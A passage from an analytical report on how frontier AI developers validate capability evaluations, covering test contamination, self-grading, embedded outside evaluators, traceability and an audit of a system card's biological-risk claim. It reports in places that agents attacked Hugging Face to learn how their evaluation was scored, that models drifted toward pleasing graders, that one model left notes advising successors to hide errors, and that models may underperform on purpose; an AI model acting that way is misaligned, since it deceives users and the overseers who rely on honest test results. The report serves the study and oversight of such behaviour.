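The program also adds noise to the threshold, so an analyst can't find the exact held-out answer by asking many similar questions. With these protections, the amount of held-out data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the number of times the two answers disagree. One set can therefore answer a great many questions, provided few of them expose overfitting. In the experiment with random columns, the program's estimates stayed close to the true 50 per cent.

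The method is hard to use on a frontier suite. It needs a second set of items similar to the held-out ones, and a model's web-scale training data are too different from a cyber suite to serve as that set. A developer could solve this by dividing the suite into an open half and a sealed half. The noise the method requires is a bigger obstacle. In the experiment, the noise was about one percentage point for 10,000 items, which is 1/√n. By the same formula, a suite of 50 expert-written tasks would need noise of about 14 points, enough to hide most of the differences a developer would care about.

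#### How much harm reuse does in practice

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years with less damage than the theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but those that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images, not to adaptive reuse.

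That is good evidence that not every old test is worthless. It is less reassuring for a developer who has to meet a safety threshold and so needs accurate scores as well as accurate rankings. Developers also choose among more versions than outsiders usually see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on a public chatbot leaderboard before it released Llama 4. A reader who saw only the best result could not have accounted for the other 26.

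A developer can at least record how many model versions were tested on the suite, who saw the results and in how much detail. An assessor can then judge how much weight to give the final score. Given EASA's warning about iteration, a sensible default is to stop treating a sealed test set as independent once the developer has used its results to change the model.

### Developers who grade their own tests

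Most of the evidence in a frontier safety case comes from the company that wants to release the model. Its staff choose the tasks, how long to keep trying, and how to count doubtful results. The last choice alone can put a model above or below a threshold, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

A team can bias its results without being dishonest. If it expects a model to fail, it will probably accept a failure without checking it, but look for a bug in the test when the model succeeds. As this repeats, the errors that remain lean towards what the team expected. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using outside assessors, saying they provide "additional protections against self-confirmation".

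SMIRK's separate verification team found faults that the internal tests had missed, but it worked with an agreed set of requirements. An outside team testing a frontier model has to decide what to test as well as how to test it. If the developer chooses what to test, the team loses much of its independence.

### When the model looks for the scoring rules

AMLAS protects verification data from people but not from the model. That protection wasn't needed for a system such as a pedestrian detector, which only receives an image and returns a box. A frontier model that works with tools may be able to look for information about its own test. According to METR's August 2026 report on the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

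Training can encourage models to focus on how they are scored. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its earlier work with OpenAI found that models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's request as reinforcement learning continued. Information might also pass from one model to the next. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions during training, advising them to hide errors from users.

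For a model like this, the verification log also has to cover the model itself. It should record where the answers and the scoring program were kept, whether the model could have reached them, and what reviewers found when they read the record of the model's actions. Reviewers can't tell from the score alone whether the model earned it by doing the task. If the model looked for the answers or the scoring program, the safety case should include that as a finding about its behaviour, whatever is done with the score.

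### Private tests and fresh ones

The obvious way to prevent contamination is to keep the test private. ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, has public, semi-private and private sets of puzzles for AI systems. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so the developers receive the puzzles even if they promise not to keep them. The private set is for competition entries that run without an internet connection.

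Developers can adapt their systems to a secret test set if they repeatedly receive scores on it. In *ARC Prize 2024: Technical Report*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues acknowledged that several competitions had used the same 100 private puzzles and that entrants had received as many as 10,000 scores on them. Each score gave a little information about the hidden puzzles, and the organisers saw a risk of overfitting.

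The company being tested may also have access to a private test set. OpenAI paid for the original 300 problems in FrontierMath and owned them. Epoch AI, which produced them, confirmed in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set of about 50 whose solutions Epoch would hold back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to this agreement, outsiders had to rely on its promise for most of the benchmark, whereas a hold-out set lets Epoch compare a model's scores on the held-out problems with its scores on the rest.

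The holder of a private test also needs good security. METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a small non-profit with unpublished tests for several leading developers is still an attractive target.

Writing new tasks for each model deals with both contamination and reuse, but experts have to write them and other experts have to check them. The new set may also be harder or easier than the old one, as it was for the rebuilt image collection. Evaluators can reduce this last problem by testing an older model on both sets. If it scores 40 per cent on the old tasks and 30 per cent on the new ones, either the new tasks are harder or the old score was inflated, and the evaluators have to find out which before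 comparing the next model with a fixed threshold.

### Knowing the tests well enough to draw out ability

Developers can object that keeping the tasks secret also creates false reassurance. A model may need the right prompts, suitable tools and many attempts to show what it can do, and people who know the tasks are best able to find that combination. An outsider who runs unfamiliar tasks with a poorly prepared set-up may record a low score that a competent attacker would easily beat.

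The objection holds for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, but elicitation and verification can use different tasks. A developer with 150 tasks on breaking into networks could use 100 of them to work out the prompts, the tools and any extra training. It would then freeze that set-up and hand it to a separate team, which would run it on the other 50 tasks, which had been kept sealed.

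When a low score is the reassuring result, the first score on the sealed tasks can understate the risk. A set-up that fits the 100 open tasks too closely will do worse on the sealed ones, while an attacker can spend weeks adapting to a single target. The testers should therefore record the first sealed score and then keep improving the set-up on the sealed tasks. If the model completes 30 per cent with the frozen set-up and 45 per cent after another week's work, the first figure estimates how it would do against a new target without further preparation. The second is closer to what a patient attacker would get, so the developer has to compare that figure with the threshold. The 50 sealed tasks cannot then be reused as unseen tests.

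Less information therefore has to stay hidden than in AMLAS. Testers can use detailed knowledge of the tasks to raise the model's score without weakening an inability argument, but the argument is weaker if the developer uses that knowledge to train the model to refuse or fail those tasks, or to decide which results to report.

### Government and non-profit testers

Outside testing began with informal arrangements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes some of the limits of the early examination of GPT-4. The testers, who later became METR, had said that to judge the model reliably, they would need to experiment on its final version and train it further themselves. By July 2025, OpenAI was reporting in a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. It named the American and British government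 institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside organisations it worked with.

The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government, so its budget doesn't depend on pleasing a developer. Its access can still depend on a developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must let EASA examine the evidence for a new design to get it certified.

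Some outside evaluators review the developer's own case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report, draws on an earlier review. For that earlier review, the reviewers saw five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. Even with such access, outsiders are criticising evidence that the developer assembled, so they may never think to ask about a test that the developer left out.

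### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The two companies have since done this in different ways.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

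Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators work on a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

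- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. They will examine whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, choosing its own priorities within that run. A second assessment will test the systems that monitor models.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says it wants to learn how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
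- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Transluce's review is closest to data validation in AMLAS, since Transluce assesses whether the tests themselves are good enough. METR's first assessment is closer to independent verification because METR designs its own searches and experiments, although its agreement with OpenAI determines which run METR examines.

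#### What the evaluators may see and say

Apollo's terms show the limits most clearly. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and that Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge.

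A stricter rule applies to information from conversations with staff. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had rerun a safety test until it passed, Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but outside readers might not learn what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

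Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carrying the NPR story, adds that if employees outside an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet the September pledge.

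The restriction on conversations matters particularly for verification data because there may be no formal record of how many model versions were run on a test set or who saw the results. The people who ran the tests would know, and an evaluator who can't talk to them freely will find it hard to complete the log that AMLAS calls for.

#### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes reasonably close to meeting the financial part of this standard. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though developers have given it free computing credits in the past. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered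 buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays any of its four assessors for this work.

Operational dependence is harder to avoid, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and control the evaluators' access. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may worry that it will not be invited back, even if nobody threatens this. Requiring a regulator or an independent body to assign evaluators would remove that worry, much as ISO 26262 takes authority over release out of the reviewer's chain of command.

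If the developer lets them, embedded evaluators can search training data for test items, read the code that runs the tests and count how often a suite was used, which no outside tester could do. Until the autumn of 2026, almost nobody outside the developers could check whether a suite was independent. Embedded evaluators are less suited to holding the sealed test, because they work on the company's premises and equipment, where the company could in principle see every item they run. A developer making a claim about severe harm would do better to have one outside group inspect its records and another, working off-site, keep the verification data and run it once.

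## Can each test be traced to a safety requirement?

A test score may have no bearing on whether a model is safe, even if an outside group kept the test sealed, ran it once and reported the score honestly. Somebody also has to show which safety requirement the test checks and which harm that requirement would prevent. Safety engineers do this through traceability, which means recording links from each hazard to a requirement, from the requirement to the data and tests that check it, and from those to a result, so that a reader can follow the links from hazard to result or back.

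### From a hazard to a result

For the pedestrian detector, the chain that AMLAS asks for looks like this:

1. The hazard is that the car hits someone on a crossing.
2. The safety requirement allocated to the detector is that it identifies pedestrians in their correct position from 50 metres away. This would apply whatever technology the engineers used.
3. The ML safety requirements include an accuracy of at least 0.93.
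4. The data requirements include pictures in every kind of light the car will meet.
5. At least one verification activity, either a test or a mathematical proof, checks each ML safety requirement.
6. The team records a result for each requirement.

Hawkins and colleagues also want a written justification for these steps. An accuracy of 0.93 might be too low to keep people safe, so experts review the figure, or the team simulates a car whose detector meets the requirements to see what happens at the crossing. The team must also explain anything that the ML safety requirements leave out. For example, the detector's response time depends on the hardware, so the team can't verify it by testing the network alone and has to check it after installation.

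Each requirement must also trace back to a safety outcome. AMLAS limits ML safety requirements to those that affect safe operation, so a team can require the model's decisions to be easy to interpret only if it shows how this affects safety. A test that treats all errors alike can also fail to reflect the hazard. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70, but a plain accuracy score counts both errors equally.

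### Keeping a car in its lane

AMLAS gives little guidance on how to write traceable requirements. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's position, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second (about 70 mph) in lanes 3.7 metres wide.

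| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour |
| Lane-detection component | Keep to the 0.66-metre tolerance for both lane boundaries, and limit false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
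| Neural network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall (the share of real markings found) above 0.910, precision (the share of detections that are real) above 0.995, and a limit on position error |

The case study's other limits imply 100 frames a second, so the car would travel about 44 metres in 143 frames. A traceability table links each requirement for the component and the network to the paragraph that justifies it, which helps a sceptical reader find weak reasoning.

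One of these is the accuracy requirement. Shahbeigi and colleagues first calculate that the network may be wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They allow for errors that persist from one frame to the next because successive pictures look alike. They then lower the requirement to 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They cite safeguards elsewhere in the system and offline validation results, but give no figures for either. Their limits on recall and precision for the same network still use the stricter 2.7 per cent.

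The limit on position error also has a problem with its units. It requires a mean squared error below "0.66 m", to match the 0.66 metres allowed one level up, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. If the network placed both lane markings 0.8 metres too far to the left in every frame, its mean squared error would be 0.64 square metres. It would pass, even though the car's estimated position would be wrong by more than the perception requirement allows. Shahbeigi and colleagues may have meant the square root. They published both requirements and the link between them, without which an outsider could not raise the question.

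Their chain stops before the data because they leave data-set requirements to future work. They prepare for those requirements by dividing the ODD into smaller parts, such as a motorway in sun and the same motorway in rain, and attaching the network's requirements to each part. They also record the conditions they leave out, such as air temperature, which may not affect lane detection. An engineer could then finish the chain by requiring pictures taken in rain and testing recall on them separately.

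### The semantic gap

At each level of the lane-keeping example, the engineers replace an intention with something a program can calculate. The goal of driving safely becomes a limit on the network's recall. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what the written requirements specify the "semantic gap". Ordinary software has this gap too, but it is wider when a learned component takes over judgements that an accountable person used to make. Society lets a qualified driver judge what distance is safe in fog, but the designer of a learned component has to turn that judgement into numbers before anyone drives the car, for surroundings that nobody can fully describe.

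Developers may be tempted to leave the requirement vague and let the training data define it. Hawkins and colleagues see this as a serious problem for rare events such as accidents, because the data may include few examples and the developer still has to show that the system controls the risk.

Data can also be an unreliable record of what people meant. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81 per cent of their second labels were consistent with their first. Retraining is also a problem, because a link justified for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

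Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few practical solutions in the literature. One proposal uses a matrix to show which elements of six kinds of engineering model are related, but it doesn't explain why. Shahbeigi and Hawkins prefer satisfaction arguments, which are written explanations of how a design meets a requirement. Frontier developers could easily produce a spreadsheet that pairs each risk with a benchmark without explaining how the two are connected. EASA's use of the operating domain as a proxy for traceability is less helpful for frontier AI, because a general-purpose model has no such domain.

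### A chain for a cyber claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest published equivalent for a frontier model. It sets out an inability argument, which holds that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because the model lacks the necessary capabilities. The developer divides the risk into risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target, then chooses proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real attack.

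The template works through one risk model in full. In it, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to attack critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The claim is that the model can't make this person as good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. The developer compares the scores with what people at each skill level can do.

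The table marks a link as argued if the template gives a reason and names the evidence a developer would need. A link is assumed if the template states it without support, and missing if nothing in the template serves the same purpose as the AMLAS step.

| Link | What has to be true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All severe risks to cyber risk | The list of risk areas is adequate | Assumed, and left to a wider safety case |
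| Cyber risk to types of attack | Conventional and novel attacks are the only types | Assumed |
| Novel attacks to a test | A test checks whether the model enables them | Missing; the developer relies on monitoring after release |
| Conventional attacks to risk models | The chosen risk models include the easiest ways to cause harm | Argued, from earlier research and outside review |
| Risk model to proxy tasks | The tasks and score thresholds reflect real ability | Argued, from experiments and expert estimates |
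| Risk model to proxy tasks | No other feature of the tasks matters | Assumed |
| Proxy tasks to data requirements | The task sets have stated properties, such as coverage and independence | Missing |
| Proxy tasks to test set-up | The way of running the tasks suits the risk model | Argued, from expert input |
| Test set-up to result | The model scored below the threshold | Argued, from the score and a second review |
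| Result to ability | The testers tried hard enough, and the model did not underperform on purpose | Argued, from records of the testing and further training |
| Result to ability | Nothing else could have made the score misleadingly low | Assumed |

The assumptions deserve more attention than the template gives them. Goemans and colleagues' definitions don't quite support their claim that the division into conventional and novel attacks is true by logic because the two are opposites. They define a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are well understood and already in use, and a novel attack as one that uses AI for methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has tried fits neither definition.

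The more serious assumption is that the proxy tasks are adequate overall if the choice of tasks and the thresholds are adequate. But a set of well-chosen tasks with a sound threshold might contain only 20 tasks, and a model that solved six of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 52 per cent. The missing requirements on data would help, because a rule about the number of tasks would require someone to justify stopping at 20.

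Evidence about how the developer built the model is also nearly absent, because the template starts with tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues make much the same objection to frontier safety cases.

### Reading the chain in both directions

Tracing each requirement to its tests shows what nobody has tested. In the template, this includes novel attacks and every risk model except the easiest ones. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model that can't help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. That is reasonable for people but less so for models, whose strengths and weaknesses often differ from ours.

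The template also leaves a requirement untested because it defines "uplift" as raising an attacker to a higher level of skill. An apprentice who uses a model to attack 1,000 companies instead of ten receives no uplift by this definition, but the cyber risk has grown, and no test in the template would detect the increase. Goemans and colleagues recommend further work on the scale and frequency of attacks, and on systems that attack without a human. The top claim also covers only deployment, so it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation.

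Tracing each test back to a requirement shows which results support none. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, appears in the template only as a place where testers can learn about new ways to get the best out of a model. If a developer put its SWE-bench score beside the cyber results, a reader might mistake it for more evidence of safety, although no claim in the template depends on it. The developer may have good reasons to run the test, but it should leave the score out of the safety argument unless it can say which claim the score supports.

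Tracing each test to a safety requirement would also show which steps the water-company suite described earlier leaves untested. Reporting only the total of 200 tests and the low overall score would hide those gaps.

### How reviewers have judged the links

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0 to examine the cyber template. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed this method for deciding how much confidence a safety case deserves. The reviewer first checks that each step follows logically from the ones below it, then looks for reasons to doubt a step, called defeaters, and finally decides whether any remaining doubts are acceptable.

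Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state the condition that makes each step valid. In one of Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical examples, the developer claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and supports this with a time limit for each activity. The limits are enough only if no time passes between the activities, so the safety case has to include that as a separate claim, which a reviewer can dispute. For the proxy tasks, the corresponding condition would be that a model that fails them can't help a non-expert attack a power station.

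The method also separates the confidence a test adds from the confidence the assessor already had. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a small model can't help with an attack before seeing the test results, and 92 per cent sure afterwards. The final figure is high, but the test added only two percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues treat the lowest link in the argument as the most secure. If a reviewed result shows that the model scored below the apprentice baseline, the claim that it did so follows directly. Doubts arise higher in the argument, when someone uses that score to draw a conclusion about attacks on real infrastructure. More runs of the same exercises would do little to resolve those doubts.

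Their checklist of defeaters includes several faults that a trace could expose:

- An evaluation offered as evidence that a model lacks an ability may itself assume that AI systems lack it.
- "Uplift" may have a stricter meaning in the claims near the top than in the claims that support them.
- The evaluators may have picked an unusually difficult proxy task, which makes failure more likely. The remedy in the checklist is to replace it with an easier one.

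#### Small doubts in a long chain

Even small doubts add up when a claim depends on every link. If the claim needs n parts to be true, and the confidence in each part is P<sub>i</sub>, then

P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − P<sub>2</sub>) + … + (1 − P<sub>n</sub>)].

As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues assign probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent to three claims about taking a model offline. If everything else were certain, the doubts about these claims would add up to 70 per cent, so confidence in the conclusion would be at least 30 per cent. If the claims were also independent, confidence would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43 per cent.

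For a fragment with seven parts, they found that 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. This fragment concerns monitoring and shutdown, so the result doesn't measure how weak the proxy-task link is. But the arithmetic would apply to any chain of the same form, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. A developer could do better by supporting a claim with several kinds of evidence, so that the claim could still hold if one of them failed.

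The exact percentages deserve little trust. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using such figures only for comparison, for example to decide which link to strengthen first. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and one positively.

Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely each defeater in the template is to hold. They put the chance that evaluators under pressure would choose biased tasks at 66 per cent, and the chance that combined scores would miss real abilities at 68 per cent. These estimates came from 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with different roles in their instructions. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The method did well on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes. That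 is limited reassurance, because nobody can look up whether an evaluator's choice of tasks was biased. The list of defeaters is therefore more useful than the percentages.

#### A management standard is not a trace

Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed interest in safety cases. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, national and international risk-management standards, including ISO 42001, inform the company's approach to severe risks. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might evade human oversight.

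ISO 42001 concerns how an organisation manages its AI work. An audit against it could show that a company has a procedure for choosing tests and that staff follow it, but not that a particular set of cyber exercises reflects what a criminal needs to do. In the template, such audits are minor, indirect evidence that the testers made a proper effort. OpenAI would still need an argument for each link between a risk and a score.

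### Benchmarks that came before the requirement

AMLAS starts with a hazard and works towards a test. Frontier developers often work in the other direction. Researchers publish a benchmark to compare models, it becomes popular, and a developer later cites it as evidence about a risk. The objection is that linking a benchmark to a risk afterwards only labels it and doesn't show that it measures that risk. The label can be wrong, as when Prandi and colleagues counted questions about bias as tests for "harmful manipulation".

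AMLAS allows teams to reuse existing data if they justify the choice in writing, as with the German road-sign images. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of using JAAD, a public collection of road scenes, to develop a pedestrian detector. JAAD is clearly relevant because it has extensive labels and shows people in many poses. But it includes a limited range of crossings, so the team may have to explain why that range is enough for the roads where the car will drive. Even if a data set's makers have documented their work, the new team may need to check that the labels are good enough for its own use.

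Goemans and colleagues similarly propose reusing exercises from Cybench, an existing set of capture-the-flag tasks. An AMLAS-style rationale would state which step of the attack each exercise represents and how the exercise differs from a real target. For example, an exercise is easier because it has a hidden string to find and a defined end, while an attacker on a real network may not know what to look for or when to stop. Other differences, such as a short time limit, could make the exercise harder, and those matter more in an inability argument.

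The reply holds for JAAD, but JAAD is an easy case because both the data set and the detector concern pedestrians at crossings. A benchmark designed to rank models may omit tasks that a safety test needs. Designers have a reason to drop tasks that every model solves, since these don't help to rank models, but an inability argument needs the easiest tasks that an attacker must complete.

A written rationale also does little to prevent selective reporting. One defeater Goemans and colleagues list is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Suppose a developer runs 20 public cyber benchmarks and the model exceeds the threshold on six. The developer could report only the other 14, with a plausible rationale for each, and every link in the resulting trace would look sound. To prevent this, the developer would have to write the rationales before seeing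 the scores and list every test it ran, including those it decided not to use.

### What traceability costs

A rule for frontier AI evaluations could read: "For each safety claim, the developer must record the risk model, the tasks, the threshold and the result. Before the test, it must write down the reason for each link between them. It must also list every requirement that has no test and every test it ran that supports no requirement."

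Traceability is the easiest of the data requirements to adopt, provided that the developer only has to record the links between tests and safety requirements. This takes far less work than the biology trial or the SWE-bench audits did. It needs no new tests, and a developer with a safety framework should already have lists of risks and evaluations. Traceability also doesn't depend on a fixed operating domain, because the chain of links can start from a risk model.

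Justifying the links takes much more work. To show that a threshold separates a non-expert from an apprentice, Goemans and colleagues would ideally have people at both levels attempt the tasks, a human trial like the one in biology. Each new model adds work because someone has to check whether the old reasons still apply. For severe harms, the developer may have to show the full trace to an outside assessor instead of publishing it, as with the list of untested conditions.

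The rule meets the first three conditions for meaningful application because a developer can state it, an outsider can check it, and a suite with an untested requirement or an unexplained benchmark would fail it. It meets the fourth only weakly, because a developer can complete every link with poor reasons, and a complete record doesn't in itself make the model safer. The benefit comes when someone reads the record and objects, as a reader of SMIRK's safety case can object to its altered limit. A developer should therefore adopt traceability first, but give the record to a reviewer who is free to reject its reasons, and use the gaps in it to decide which of the more expensive checks to run.

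## What does a published system card show when checked against the requirements?

To follow a developer's reasoning from a risk to a test result, outsiders usually have to start with the system card, the document in which the developer reports a new model's tests, safeguards and risks. This section audits Anthropic's claim that its newest models have not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

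Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds in this area. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

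Anthropic has since reached the same verdict on two more models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, gives the reasons in one paragraph of the executive summary. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, quotes some biological test results from the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

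### The evidence offered for CB-2

Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming, two trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests for each of these thresholds. The results Mowshowitz quotes come from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to write a report on a difficult scientific problem. The two scenarios concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and rare-earth elements. Both are proxies because neither is a weapon.

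| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Feasibility of the reports, as scored by graders | No report to date above 3 out of 10 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 for bacteriophages, 14 of 16 for rare earths |
| Anthropic's summary of the model's abilities | Strong at literature review and computational analysis, poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter |

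The first and last rows support Anthropic's claim. A model that can't tell a new idea from a small variation on an old one is a poor replacement for a rare expert, and a plan that graders consider unworkable is of little use to an attacker.

The middle rows suggest the opposite. Sixteen hours is two eight-hour days, so if the graders' estimate is for the same number of people, the model made the work about 7.5 times as fast. Their estimate also rose by almost 80 per cent in the seven weeks between the two models. Both rows rely on people's opinions of what would have happened without the model, whereas the randomised biology trial had a comparison group. The rows still matter to the claim, because a model might let one expert do the work of several even if it could not replace an expert.

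The small number of participants also limits what the exercise can show. If all 32 had worked alone and written independent reports, and none of the reports had been feasible, the success rate among similar people could still be nearly 9 per cent. They worked in teams, so there were fewer reports and the upper limit on the success rate is higher.

### Six requirements, two passages

The table below checks the paragraph in the Opus 5.5 summary and the quoted results for Mythos 5.2 against the requirements. "Shown" means the passage gives enough information to check the requirement. "Asserted" means Anthropic gives a conclusion without that information, and "not stated" means the passage doesn't address the requirement. The verdicts apply only to these passages. The cards' detailed chapters on chemical and biological risks may contain the missing information.

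| Requirement | Opus 5.5: summary paragraph | Mythos 5.2: quoted results |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Asserted. The model's failures "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise", but the paragraph describes no task. | Asserted. The problems and the 16 hours are given, but not how they compare with a weapons project. |
| Completeness | Asserted. Anthropic refers to "our evaluation portfolio" without listing what it covers. | Not stated. There are two scenarios and no list of the skills or routes they are meant to cover. |
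| Accuracy | Not stated. Nothing explains how anyone scored the tests. | Asserted. Graders scored feasibility out of 10, with no figure for how far they agreed. |
| Representativeness | Not stated. The paragraph gives no population of users or attackers. | Not stated. Each scenario had 16 participants, but nothing says whom they represent. |
| Independence | Not stated. The paragraph mentions no outside tester. | Not stated. The graders' employer and their knowledge of earlier results are missing. |
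| Traceability | Asserted. Weaknesses lead to the verdict, but no pass mark connects them. | Asserted. The results lead to a judgement about ability, again without a pass mark. |

No entry reads "shown", partly because the passages checked are short. A summary has no room for grading instructions, but it could briefly mention who ran the tests. The Opus 5.5 summary does so in its next paragraph, on automated AI research, which says that external testing agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. The Mythos 5.1 summary likewise names METR for AI research but no one for chemical and biological risks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the 5.2 model before release, but it doesn't say whether any of them tested the model's knowledge of biology.

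The accuracy verdict for Mythos 5.2 might have been worse if Anthropic had disclosed less. The system card reports that teams had "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributes partly to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. Such faults lower the scores, and a determined attacker would have more than 16 hours to fix them. A reader therefore needs to know how many teams had these issues, and whether the other teams wrote more feasible reports.

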